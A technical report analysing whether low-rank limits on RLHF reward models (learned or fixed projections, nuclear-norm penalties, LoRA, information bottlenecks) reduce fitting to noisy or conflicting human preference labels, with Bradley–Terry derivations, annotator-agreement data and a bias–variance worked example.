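# Does low-rank regularisation of reward models reduce fitting to noisy preference labels?

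## How a reward model learns from comparisons, and what counts as noise

A reward model is a neural network that scores an answer to a prompt with a single number. Developers train it on human comparisons to give the higher score to whichever of two answers people prefer. It then stands in for human judgement in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of turning a language model that only continues text into an assistant. People's choices often conflict, and a large network can memorise the conflicts as well as learn what the choices have in common. Low-rank regularisation is one proposed remedy. It restricts the network's features, weights or weight updates to a few independent directions, on the theory that these will capture the shared signal and leave no capacity for fitting individual mistakes. How well that can work depends on what kind of mistakes the labels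 contain.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the method to two groups that independently proposed, in 2011, to infer an agent's goal from comparisons between behaviours. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied it to deep networks. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one, and from these choices agents learned Atari games and simulated robot movements. Asking a person about every action would have been impractical, but because the agents trained on a learned reward, the researchers needed human feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that learning the reward separately also lets developers train the reward model with ordinary supervised methods and evaluate it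 by itself.

### From comparisons to a score

Each training example holds a prompt x and two answers, one of which an annotator has picked. The Bradley–Terry model is the usual assumption about how the pick depends on the rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function, and the margin is the difference between the two rewards. At a margin of 0, either answer is equally likely to be preferred. At a margin of 1, the answer with the higher reward is preferred 73% of the time, and at a margin of 3, 95% of the time. Adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities, because they depend only on the margin. Elo ratings in chess work the same way. The formula is at least roughly right for some real data. HH-RLHF is Anthropic's widely used set of comparisons of chat answers. The paper that introduced it,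 *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), found that reward models trained on the helpfulness half predicted crowdworkers' choices at very nearly the rates the formula implies.

The network consists of an encoder and a small head. The encoder, usually a language model, reads the prompt and answer and computes a feature vector h(x, y), called the representation. The head turns this vector into the reward. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng et al., 2024) describes the common arrangement, in which the encoder starts as a copy of the fine-tuned language model and the head is one linear layer, so that r = w·h + b. The margin is then w·(h(x, A) − h(x, B)), because b cancels.

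Training minimises the logistic loss over N comparisons:

L = −(1/N) Σ log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

Suppose 100 people label the same pair and 55 choose A. The loss on that pair is lowest at a margin of 0.2, which corresponds to a 55% probability of choosing A. With a single label, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows in the labelled direction, whether or not the label is right. A network flexible enough to treat every pair separately can therefore push its training loss towards zero by fitting every label with a large margin, including the wrong ones. Wrong labels on clear pairs also produce the largest gradients. The slope of the loss with respect to the margin has size 1 − σ(margin), which is about 0.05 when the network scores the labelled response higher by 3, and about 0.95 when it scores that response lower by 3.

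### From the score to a policy

The policy is the language model that developers optimise against the reward, and the reference policy is the same model before optimisation. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy π to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own answers, of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)). It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the optimised policy favours answers that the reference policy rarely produced. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. According to Wang and colleagues, the penalty preserves variety in the answers and keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. The coefficient β sets the penalty's strength. In the HH-RLHF work, Anthropic's researchers set β to 0.001 and the divergence typically stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty typically lowered the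 reward by less than 0.1, and they suspected that they could have omitted it.

Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest reward, without training the policy. Anthropic called this rejection sampling and used it, mostly with n = 16, to collect further comparisons. If u is the fraction of the reference policy's answers that score lower than a given answer, then u is uniform between 0 and 1 under the reference policy and has density n·u^(n−1) under best-of-n. If no two answers tie, the KL divergence of best-of-n from the reference policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, or 1.8 nats for n = 16 and 3.2 nats for n = 64.

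Either procedure seeks out answers with high scores, and some scores are high by mistake.

### Overfitting, bias and variance

A model overfits when it fits chance features of its training data that will not recur. For example, a reward model might use an unusual word in one mislabelled pair to reproduce the wrong label. This lowers its training loss, but its predictions on new comparisons do not improve and may get worse.

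Statistical bias is the error that remains because the model class cannot represent the true function. A reward model that could measure only length and politeness would score factual accuracy wrongly, however many labels it was trained on.

Variance is the error that comes from which data happened to be drawn. A different sample of prompts and annotators would have produced somewhat different rewards, and variance measures how much the rewards differ across such samples. It usually shrinks with more data and grows with the model's flexibility, though large networks follow the flexibility rule only loosely. One of the organising questions of *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) is why high-capacity models avoid the failures that naive complexity measures predict.

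Any regulariser adds some bias to reduce variance. Regularisation was part of the original method for learning reward models from comparisons. Christiano and colleagues penalised large weights and tuned the penalty to keep the loss on held-out comparisons between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss.

### Four reasons why labels conflict

The survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) groups the sources of annotator disagreement into the data, the task and the annotators. It also marks whether each source produces random or systematic variation, since a model can learn only the systematic kind. For reward models, it helps to separate four cases because extra data affect each differently.

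The simplest kind of noise is the random slip, where an annotator misreads an answer or presses the wrong key and would choose differently on a second look. Christiano and colleagues allowed for slips in their loss by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers uniformly at random, because people make some errors even when one clip is far better. Half of all random answers are right by luck, so this amounts to a flip rate η (the share of comparisons whose label is reversed) of 5%. As long as η is below one half, most labels will still favour the better answer, and collecting more of them will show which answer that is. But an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit will underestimate the margin between the answers even with unlimited labels. Flips turn a preference probability P into η + (1 − 2η)P, so with η at 10% a true margin of 3 produces an 86% preference instead of 95%, and the fit converges on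 a margin of 1.8. Modelling the slips in the loss corrects for this if the assumed rate is about right.

When two answers are about equally good, labellers can disagree without either making a mistake. Wang and colleagues give an example from HH-RLHF in which a user wants help with an outdoor running routine. One answer asks what kind of running the user is interested in, and the other asks what kind of program. They trained ten reward models on the same data in different random orders, and the average margin for this pair was 0.0027. On validation pairs with margins near zero, GPT-4's labels matched the original human labels 54.4% of the time, little better than chance. The Bradley–Terry model can represent such pairs with a preference probability near 50%, and its estimate does converge on the right value with more labels, but slowly.

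Annotators can also disagree consistently. One person prefers short answers and another prefers thorough ones, and both would choose the same way tomorrow. More labels from the same two people only measure their tastes more precisely. Labels from more people converge on the share of the population that prefers each answer, which removes the effect of who happened to be hired but not the disagreement itself. A single score fitted to such data is at best a precisely estimated compromise. Sometimes no scores can match the majority's choices, because majority preferences can be cyclic, with most people preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

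When annotators share a systematic bias, their labels agree with one another but conflict with the quality they are meant to measure. Anthropic told its crowdworkers that lying is not helpful but did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and they often preferred answers with broken web links. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists mistaking length for helpfulness among the common errors in preference data, along with drift in annotators' standards over time. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) suggests that shifts in annotators' state during the work may push many labels the same way, but this is so far only a hypothesis with a proposed audit. More data make a reward model more confident in a shared bias. A rank limit offers no obvious protection either, because a few directions can be enough to represent a pattern common to all annotators.

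### What one noisy label is worth

A comparison's signal-to-noise ratio is how much information its label gives about the true reward difference, relative to the label's randomness. The figures in this passage are this report's own calculations from the Bradley–Terry formula, not published measurements.

A true margin of 0.2 implies a 55% preference, a lead of five points over an even split. Among n labels, the share that favours the better answer has a standard error of about 0.5/√n, and one-sided 95% confidence requires the lead to be 1.645 standard errors. That gives n = (1.645 × 0.5 / 0.05)², or about 270 labels to establish which of two answers is better. But with 270 labels the expected result only just reaches the threshold, so half of all such trials would miss it. An 80% chance of success requires about 620 labels.

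When margins are small, flipping labels at rate η multiplies the number of labels needed by about 1/(1 − 2η)². The information in one label is the squared slope of its probability with respect to the margin, divided by the label's variance. Flips multiply the slope by (1 − 2η), while the variance stays near one quarter, so the information per label is multiplied by about (1 − 2η)².

| Flip rate η | A 55% preference appears as | Information left per label | Labels needed to establish direction |
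|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 55% | 100% | about 270 |
| 10% | 54% | 64% | about 420 |
| 20% | 53% | 36% | about 750 |
| 30% | 52% | 16% | about 1,700 |
| 40% | 51% | 4% | about 6,800 |

For evenly matched responses, a flip rate of 30% leaves each label with 16% of its information, so one needs 6.25 times as many labels. For a clear pair with a margin of 3, a flip rate of 10% leaves only 24% of the information about the size of the margin, although a handful of labels still shows which response is preferred.

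No one collects hundreds of labels on one pair, but a reward model can learn from a few because it estimates the value of each feature, such as whether the answer addresses the question, from all the pairs that share it. If a feature occurs in only one pair, the model has to estimate its value from a single label, and when the two answers are about equally good, that label is almost random.

### What agreement rates measure

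Researchers usually judge noise in preference data by how often two people choose the same answer. Wang and colleagues, citing earlier datasets, put this agreement rate at about 60 to 70%. One of these datasets is HH-RLHF, where Anthropic's researchers and their crowdworkers agreed about 63% of the time on some 320 comparisons. The dataset, and therefore this sample, excludes pairs on which the crowdworker expressed only the weakest preference. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 new participants judge HH-RLHF pairs in an experiment on whether people notice that someone has swapped their choice. The participants matched the existing labels only 56.1% of the time.

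Selected annotators agree with each other more often. OpenAI screened about 40 contractors for the work in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), and those who produced the training labels agreed with each other 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time. A held-out group agreed 77.3% of the time. In *TaP* (2025), human annotators agreed almost 80% of the time on 300 pairs of answers from two different models.

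Annotator agreement rates do not translate directly into information, because random slips are not the only cause of disagreement. Close calls and differences of taste also lower agreement, while a shared bias raises it, so high agreement does not prove that the labels track quality. If random slips at a common rate η were the only cause, two annotators would agree in a share A = (1 − η)² + η² of cases, and the share of information left would be (1 − 2η)² = 2A − 1. Agreement of 63% would then mean a flip rate of about 25% with 26% of the information left, and agreement of 72.6% a flip rate of about 16% with 45% left (own arithmetic).

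Measured agreement depends on how agreement is defined as well as on the annotators. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people compared research ideas and could declare a tie. Agreement was 44.0% when only identical verdicts counted, and 90.0% when any two verdicts counted unless they favoured opposite ideas. Most of the differences were between a tie and a preference. *SocialArena* (2026) gave three annotators four labels to choose from. All three agreed on 39.18% of items and all three differed on 8.29%, so an average pair of annotators agreed on about 57% of items, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

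Filtering can change measured agreement even more. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, report a weighted kappa of 0.890 for their 40,000 comparisons. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, and the weighting penalises large differences more. But they calculated the 0.890 on annotations already selected for agreement. They collected three to five annotations per pair, kept the three closest to each other, and dropped the pair if those three were still more than two steps apart. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, used annotations before any such filtering and found 0.268 for the MultiPref dataset and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. The rating tasks differ, so filtering may not explain the whole gap.

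Separating instability from differences of taste requires asking the same person twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) did this with ten people, who judged the same pairs of chatbot answers again after three days with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better, which is consistent with many of the reversals being close calls. The sample is tiny, with a margin of error of about eleven points either way on the overall rate, and the answers drew on participants' personal histories, which is unusual material. Still, the result shows that a good part of the conflict in preference data can come from people contradicting their own earlier judgments.

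Random error is an unlikely explanation for most strong disagreements between annotators. Zhang and colleagues studied pairs on which annotators picked opposite answers, which made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. They read samples by hand and judged that matters such as length, complexity or an underspecified prompt had influenced over 75% of the disagreements. Outright errors in the answers, which some annotators may miss or weigh less, played a part in 14% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The categories overlap, and the researchers' own agreement in assigning them was moderate (a kappa just under 0.6). They also excluded pairs on which every annotator was indifferent or nearly indifferent, so we can infer little about close calls from the 75% figure.

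Even the inconsistency in one person's ratings may be systematic. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, studied scores from 0 to 100 rather than comparisons. One annotator had rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a stock greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. On a second dataset, in which people rated how harmful prompts were, the less consistent annotators gave scores about 13 points lower than the more consistent ones, and removing the inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. If that pattern is real, averaging everyone's scores converges on a more permissive standard than the more consistent annotators hold. The scale could explain part of the difference, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Consistent annotators are also not necessarily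 right, and the researchers leave open whether filtering out or reweighting inconsistent ones would improve a reward model.

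## Where a rank limit can be placed, and when it restricts anything

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its outputs. A matrix of rank 8 may take in and give out thousands of numbers, but every output is a mixture of the same 8 vectors. The most obvious place for a rank limit in a reward model is just before the reward output. Because the reward is a single number, a limit there whose directions are learned doesn't exclude any reward that the model could otherwise express.

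### Four places for a limit

One option is to shrink the final representation h before the head reads it. This vector is long: Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, give its dimension d as 2,048 for Gemma-2B and 4,096 for Llama-3.1-8B, two open language models. A projection reduces it to k numbers:

z = Uᵀh, r = a·z,

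where U is a d × k matrix and a holds k weights. Developers can learn U together with a, or they can fix U beforehand and learn only a. That choice turns out to matter more than k.

A limit can also go on a weight matrix W inside the network. Penalising the rank itself is awkward, because rank changes in whole steps while weights change gradually. The usual substitute is the nuclear norm. Any matrix stretches or shrinks a set of perpendicular input directions by certain factors, called its singular values. The rank is the number of singular values that are not zero, and the nuclear norm ‖W‖∗ is their sum. Training then minimises

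L + λ‖W‖∗.

*An Overview of Low-Rank Structures in the Training and Adaptation* (Balzano, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes the nuclear norm as the tightest convex approximation of rank. In the simple case of approximating a known matrix, where the loss is half the squared error plus λ times the nuclear norm, the best solution subtracts λ from each singular value and replaces any negative result with zero. With λ = 1, singular values of 5, 2 and 0.5 become 4, 1 and 0, so the rank falls from three to two.

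Developers can impose this penalty without intending to. If they write W as a product BA and apply ordinary weight decay, which penalises the squares of the weights, then the cheapest way to build a given W costs

min ½(‖B‖² + ‖A‖²) = ‖W‖∗, over all B and A with BA = W.

Weight decay on two factors is equivalent to a nuclear-norm penalty on their product. Balzano and colleagues show that with three or more factors, the equivalent penalty approximates the rank more closely, though it is no longer convex.

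Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) limits the change that fine-tuning makes to a weight matrix. It freezes the pretrained matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it:

W = W₀ + BA, with B of size d × r and A of size r × d.

Here r is the rank, not the reward. At d = 4,096 and r = 8, the two thin matrices hold 65,536 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. One of them starts at zero, so fine-tuning begins from the pretrained model. Balzano and colleagues point out that W may still have full rank, because only the update's rank is limited. The final representation can also change in more than r directions, because developers usually adapt several layers and the nonlinear functions between layers mix the changes.

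The fourth option limits information instead of dimension. A noisy bottleneck replaces each feature with a random draw,

z = μ(x, y) + σ(x, y)·ε, where ε is standard Gaussian noise,

and adds a penalty for the KL divergence between the distribution of z and a standard Gaussian. InfoRM, a reward model by Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), works this way. Training adjusts both the encoder, which outputs μ and σ, and a small network that computes the reward from z. For each dimension, the divergence is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). Moving the mean from 0 to 2 at σ = 1 costs 2 nats, and cutting σ from 1 to 0.1 at a mean of 0 costs 1.8 nats. The encoder can still separate two answers sharply, but it pays for doing so.

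### Why a learned projection excludes nothing

Substituting the projection into the head gives

r = a·(Uᵀh) = (Ua)·h.

Ua is a vector with d entries, like the weight vector w of an ordinary linear head. Setting k = 1, U = w and a = 1 reproduces any w, so a learned bottleneck one dimension wide can express every linear reward, including one that fits the wrong labels. This is still true if the columns of U must be perpendicular unit vectors, since U = w/‖w‖ and a = ‖w‖ also give w.

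*Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss* (Laurent and von Brecht, 2017) gives the general condition. A product of matrices has a rank no greater than the width of its thinnest layer, but it can produce every linear map if all the hidden layers are at least as wide as the input or the output, whichever is narrower. A reward model has one output, so any k ≥ 1 is enough (the application to reward heads is my own algebra). The paper also proves that, under this condition, every local minimum is a global one for any convex, differentiable loss, which includes the logistic loss. Factorising the head therefore doesn't create local minima with a worse fit. The guarantee is for linear networks only and can fail for others, as the title of a 2018 paper indicates: *Small nonlinearities in activation functions create bad local minima in neural networks*.

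When developers train the encoder too, a learned bottleneck restricts the model even less, because the encoder can compute the whole reward and place it in one coordinate of h, which a bottleneck of any width can pass on. Every reward model already has, in effect, a one-dimensional bottleneck, since the reward is a single number.

Trained networks often compress their features in this way even without a rank limit. Rangamani and Unal (2026), in *Deep Neural Regression Collapse*, trained networks to predict t numbers and measured what share of the features' variance lay outside the top t directions. The share was close to zero in the layers nearest the output. One of the tasks, estimating a person's age from a photograph, has a single output, as a reward model does. This collapse required weight decay, and *The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression* (2024) also found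 no collapse when regularisation was zero.

These experiments used numerical targets rather than comparisons, so they only make it plausible that reward models collapse too. Even if they do, a one-dimensional representation can still contain noise, because if the encoder has memorised wrong labels, the resulting errors lie in that dimension.

### A two-feature example

Suppose a frozen encoder gives each answer two features, length and accuracy. The two answers in a comparison always differ by 3 units of length and 1 unit of accuracy, and the longer answer is the more accurate one half of the time. Let the true reward be 0.2 × length + 1 × accuracy. When the shorter answer is more accurate, its true margin is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, so people prefer it 60% of the time. (The example and its numbers are own arithmetic.)

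With enough data, a learned projection to one dimension recovers this reward exactly, with U = (0.2, 1) and a = 1.

Now suppose the developers fix U beforehand along the direction in which the answers differ most, which is length, so the model learns only a. People prefer the longer answer 83% of the time when it is also more accurate and 40% of the time when it isn't, or 62% overall. The best-fitting weight is about 0.16 per unit of length. With this weight, the model predicts that people prefer the shorter, more accurate answer only 38% of the time, and more data would not correct this.

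The same projection would help if the second feature were irrelevant, such as whether the answer contains some unusual word. The feature's true weight would be zero, but a free head fitted to 100 comparisons would typically give it a weight of around 0.2, positive or negative, by chance. The fixed projection avoids this error because it removes the feature, while the learned projection can reproduce the free head's estimate, including the error.

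### What makes a limit bind

A fixed projection restricts the reward model because the labels can't change its directions. One way to choose those directions is principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. Luo and colleagues applied it to the differences h(chosen) − h(rejected) in a dataset of 550,000 comparisons. Reversing a label changes the sign of a difference but leaves it on the same line. Wrong labels therefore don't affect the components unless the average difference is subtracted first, in which case they affect them only by changing that average (own algebra). Labels are still needed to decide which end of a component means "better".

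Using one fixed direction lost very little accuracy in these experiments. On RewardBench, a test of how often reward models pick the better answer, the first component alone scored 73.5% with features from a Gemma-2B reward model, compared with 73.3% for a trained linear head on the same frozen features. With Llama3-8B features, the scores were 86.9% and 86.2%. On a second test, which covers more personal preferences, the component scored higher than the trained head with Gemma (73.5% against 71.4%) and lower with Llama (83.9% against 85.3%).

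However, both encoders came from finished reward models, so their features had already been trained to predict preferences. The largest direction of variation may well have been the reward those models had learned. An ordinary language model's features would be a harder test. The trained head also had more than 130 comparisons for each of its weights, so it had little opportunity to overfit. The result shows that one direction can be enough, but it is weak evidence that the restriction protects against noisy labels.

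A penalty on a learned projection also restricts the model, but it shrinks w rather than removing directions. A head with one output is a matrix with a single row, so its only singular value is the length of w. Weight decay on U and a therefore amounts to a penalty of λ‖w‖. At any solution other than w = 0, this has the same effect as ordinary weight decay on w with strength λ/‖w‖ (own algebra). The penalty keeps margins small, which limits how strongly the model can fit a wrong label, but developers could get the same protection from ordinary weight decay without a bottleneck.

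Without the accompanying penalty, the encoder could make the noise negligible by multiplying μ by 100 or shrinking σ towards zero. With the penalty in place, even a one-dimensional bottleneck restricts the information about an answer that reaches the head.

A rank limit does restrict the encoder, because a weight matrix inside it has thousands of outputs. The factorisation BA excluded nothing when it fed a single reward, but here it rules out every update of rank above r. Freezing the encoder is the extreme case. Either restriction limits the network's ability to create a new feature for each odd comparison. *Why LoRA Resists Label Noise* (Steele, 2026) bounds the number of arbitrary labels that a low-rank update can fit. The rank limit caps the number of directions in the update but not its size, so a rank-one update can still change the rewards a great deal.

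Limits on a learned projection also bind when the model has several outputs. Suppose it predicts m scores, one for each criterion or each group of annotators:

scores = A·Uᵀh, with A of size m × k.

AUᵀ has a rank of at most k, so the bottleneck restricts the scores exactly when k is smaller than both m and d. With five criteria and k = 2, each criterion's weights must be a mixture of the same two directions. This helps if the criteria overlap that much, and it is the basis of methods that share a few reward directions among many users. But features can be compressed too much. *Geometric Analysis of Neural Regression Collapse via Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) found that collapsed features typically had fewer degrees of freedom than their targets, and so too few to reconstruct them.

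### What gradient descent finds

Two models that can express the same reward functions may still learn different ones. This can happen when training stops early, or when many reward functions fit the data equally well and the result depends on which one gradient descent reaches. Implicit bias is the tendency of gradient descent to reach some of these functions rather than others.

For a bottleneck of width one, the difference can be worked out directly. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to w. With very small steps, an ordinary head moves in the direction −g. If the head is instead a product w = Ua whose factors start at equal length, it moves according to

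dw/dt = −‖w‖ · (g + ŵ(ŵ·g)), where ŵ is w scaled to length one.

w changes twice as fast along its current direction as perpendicular to it, and changes faster in every direction as it grows (own derivation). The two heads will usually give different rewards if they are stopped after the same amount of training.

If training continues long enough, the difference between a linear head with several layers and one with a single layer disappears. Ji and Telgarsky (2018), in *Gradient descent aligns the layers of deep linear networks*, studied linear networks with one output and logistic loss, on data where some weight vector classifies every example correctly. A linear reward head on frozen features fits this description if each example is the difference between the features of a chosen and a rejected answer. Under mild conditions on the data and the starting point, every weight matrix approaches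 rank one, but the product of the matrices converges to the same direction as a single layer, the one that maximises the smallest margin across the training examples.

That direction fits every label, including the wrong ones. Such a direction always exists when the feature differences are linearly independent, which requires at least as many features as comparisons. When no weight vector fits every label, the logistic loss has a single finite minimum, apart from degenerate cases, and by Laurent and von Brecht's theorem, factorising the head adds no other local minimum. Low-rank layers are therefore not evidence that a reward model has avoided fitting noisy labels.

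The form of the factorisation can change the solution that training reaches. In *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks*, Bartolomaeus and Rauhut (2026) studied networks in which each feature's weight is a product of its own factors. Earlier work had shown that, with infinitely small steps, such networks converge to almost sparse solutions when they start from small weights. Bartolomaeus and Rauhut extended the analysis to ordinary and stochastic gradient descent and measured how the step size affects the result. In a reward model, a head of this kind would tend to use few features, while the shared product Ua is not biased towards individual features over mixtures of them.

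The evidence for a bias towards low rank mostly concerns matrices with many outputs. Balzano and colleagues describe a theorem about deep linear networks that learn a target matrix of rank r. If the weight matrices start as scaled orthogonal matrices, gradient descent changes each one in only 2r directions. In their illustration with 30 × 30 matrices and a target of rank 3, only six singular values changed. But the theorem assumes that the target has low rank. Random errors in the target would normally give it full rank, so the theorem does not show that gradient descent separates signal from noise.

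*Implicit bias of SGD in L2-regularized linear DNNs* (2023) studies networks that fill in the missing entries of a matrix and can settle on a solution whose rank is too high. With weight decay, stochastic gradient descent has a small chance of jumping to a solution of lower rank and no chance of jumping back. Longer training can therefore remove surplus directions, but training for too long can remove real ones. This doesn't help a reward head with a single output, because reducing its rank from one to zero would give every answer the same reward.

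Some evidence also comes from language models. Deep LoRA adds a third matrix between LoRA's two, which strengthens the bias towards low rank. Balzano and colleagues compared the two methods by fine-tuning BERT, an older language model, to judge how similar two sentences are. Ordinary LoRA used all 8 available directions in every layer, whereas Deep LoRA used fewer and left most layers with an update of rank zero. Deep LoRA also did better on test data when training examples were scarce. This benefit would be useful in a reward model, but the experiment did not involve preference labels or deliberately added errors.

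Theory is almost entirely about linear networks, as Balzano and colleagues acknowledge, so it is of little help in predicting whether the benefit would carry over. *Deep Linear Networks can Benignly Overfit when Shallow Ones Do* (2022) cites work suggesting that there may be no simple formula for the implicit bias of even a two-layer network with a common type of nonlinearity.

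## The bias–variance case for a rank limit

Restricting a reward model to a few fixed directions removes some of the signal and most of the noise. For a linear reward on frozen features, a short calculation gives how much of each is removed and how many directions are worth keeping.

### The error with k fixed components

Let x be the difference between the feature vectors of the two answers in a comparison. Take its principal components in order of decreasing variance. Dividing each component by its standard deviation puts x into whitened coordinates, which are uncorrelated and all have variance 1. In these coordinates the true margin is

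m = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θ_d x_d.

The signal in component j is θ_j², the amount that component contributes to the variance of the margin. A rank-k model estimates the first k weights from the labels and sets the others to zero, so its bias is the total signal in the components it drops.

The variance depends on how much each label reveals about the weights. One comparison carries information p(1 − p)·xxᵀ, where p = σ(m) is the probability of preferring the first answer. When margins are small, p(1 − p) is close to ¼, and in whitened coordinates xxᵀ averages to the identity matrix. So n comparisons provide information of n/4 about each weight, and each estimated weight has a variance of about 4/n. On a new pair, an error in weight j changes the margin by x_j times that error. Since x_j² averages 1, the k variances simply add up:

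expected squared error of the margin ≈ Σ_{j>k} θ_j² + 4k/n.

The step from information to variance is standard. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) shows that, for linear rewards on fixed features, the weights that minimise the logistic loss become normally distributed around the true ones as n grows, with the inverse of the information as their covariance. The paper also proves a finite-sample bound on the squared error that grows in proportion to the number of features divided by n. The constant in this bound gets worse as the possible margins get larger, because labels on clear pairs carry little information about the size of the margin. At a margin of 3, p(1 − p) is 0.045, less than a fifth of its value at zero.

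Ordinary regression has the same structure. *A Risk Comparison of Ordinary Least Squares vs Ridge Regression* (Dhillon, Foster and colleagues, 2011) derives an error of σ²k/n plus the signal in the dropped components, where σ² is the noise variance of one measurement. A comparison between two nearly equal answers therefore gives about as much information as a direct measurement of the margin with a noise variance of 4. *Dimensionality reduction, regularization, and generalization in overparameterized regressions* (2020) gives a similar decomposition that also covers cases with more features than examples.

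### A worked example

Suppose the representation has 4,096 features. That is the width that Lee, Sun and Liu (2024), in *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, give for the last layer of the reward model behind OpenAI's InstructGPT. Let the signal in component j be 0.1/j², and let there be 10,000 comparisons. The total signal is then 0.164, so a typical margin is about 0.4 and people prefer the better answer about 58% of the time. (All figures for this example are own calculations.)

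Adding a component helps only if its signal is larger than 4/n, which is 0.0004 here. Component 15 passes this test and component 16 just misses it, so the error is practically the same at either cutoff.

| Components kept | Bias | Variance | Total error | Total error with 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (same reward for every answer) | 0.164 | 0 | 0.164 | 0.164 |
| 1 | 0.064 | 0.0004 | 0.065 | 0.067 |
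| 6 | 0.015 | 0.0024 | 0.018 | 0.030 |
| 16 | 0.006 | 0.0064 | 0.0125 | 0.046 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.040 | 0.041 | 0.25 |
| 4,096 | 0 | 1.64 | 1.64 | 10.2 |

With all 4,096 features, the model's error is ten times what it would be if it gave every answer the same reward. If the features are normally distributed, this full model still ranks new pairs better than chance, giving the higher reward to the truly better answer in about 60% of them. The 16-component model does so in about 91%.

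Even a perfect reward model would match only 58% of new human labels, so agreement with them would hide much of this difference. The 16-component model would also match about 58%, and the full model about 52%. The predicted probabilities differ more. A lemma in Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, uses the fact that the logistic function has a slope of at most ¼, so the average error in a preference probability is at most a quarter of the root-mean-square error in the margin. This upper bound is about 3 percentage points with 16 components and 32 points with all of them.

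The figure of 1.64 is almost certainly too low. The 4/n formula assumes many more comparisons than weights, but this example has fewer than three comparisons per weight. *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression* (Sur and Candès, 2018) shows that when features and examples grow in a fixed ratio, the estimates vary far more than the classical formula predicts. *The Asymptotic Distribution of the MLE in High-dimensional Logistic Models* (2020) shows that they are also biased, with estimated effects larger in magnitude than the true ones. In ordinary regression with normally distributed features, the exact variance has n − k − 1 in place of n, and this correction alone would raise 1.64 to 2.8. At k = 16 it changes almost nothing, so the true advantage of the rank limit in this example is larger than the table suggests.

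Random flips make a tighter limit worthwhile. At a flip rate of 30%, each label keeps 16% of its information, so the variance per component rises from 0.0004 to 0.0025 and the best k falls to 6. These figures assume a loss that corrects for the flip rate. An uncorrected fit would shrink all the weights to about 40% of their true size, but the best k would be the same.

In practice, developers don't know the signal in each component, so they would have to choose k by comparing models on held-out labels. This is enough to reject the full model but not to find the exact optimum. Even with about 20,000 held-out comparisons, twice as many as the training set contains, a test based on logistic loss would distinguish k = 6 from k = 16 only half of the time. A moderate mistake in k does little harm, since the error is 0.018 at k = 6 and 0.0125 at the optimum.

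### When the signal lies in later components

The example favours a rank limit because the first components, which vary most, also carry the most signal. Principal component analysis doesn't guarantee this, as the earlier example with length and accuracy showed.

Suppose instead that the same total signal is spread evenly over components 1,000 to 1,100. A model with 16 components discards all of it. Its error of 0.171 is slightly worse than that of giving every answer the same reward, because estimating 16 useless weights adds variance. Keeping the first 1,100 components removes the bias but raises the variance to 0.44. With 10,000 comparisons, no cutoff beats a constant reward. With 100,000 comparisons, the variance at k = 1,100 falls to 0.044 and the larger model becomes useful, while the 16-component model's error stays at about 0.164 however much more data is added.

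A model restricted to the right 101 components would have an error of only 0.04 even with 10,000 comparisons. But the developers would have to know which components those are, and using the labels to choose them would reintroduce noise. Each relevant weight is about 0.04 in size, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.02. If the developers kept every component with an estimated weight above 0.04 in absolute value, they would keep about 50 of the relevant components and about 175 irrelevant ones.

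How closely real reward models resemble either version has to be tested empirically. Luo and colleagues' one-component result doesn't settle the question, because their encoders were already trained reward models.

### Ridge penalties and early stopping

Rank truncation isn't the only way to reduce variance. A ridge penalty, which is weight decay on the head, adds λ‖w‖² to the loss. Early stopping ends gradient descent before the fit has converged. For squared loss, all three methods take the unregularised estimate of each component and multiply it by a factor that depends on λ_j, the variance of component j before whitening:

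- truncation: 1 if λ_j is at least λ, otherwise 0
- ridge: λ_j / (λ_j + λ)
- early stopping after time t, from zero weights: 1 − e^(−λ_j t).

Ridge and early stopping therefore also favour the directions in which answers vary most, but they gradually reduce the weight on the others. When margins are small, the logistic loss behaves in nearly the same way.

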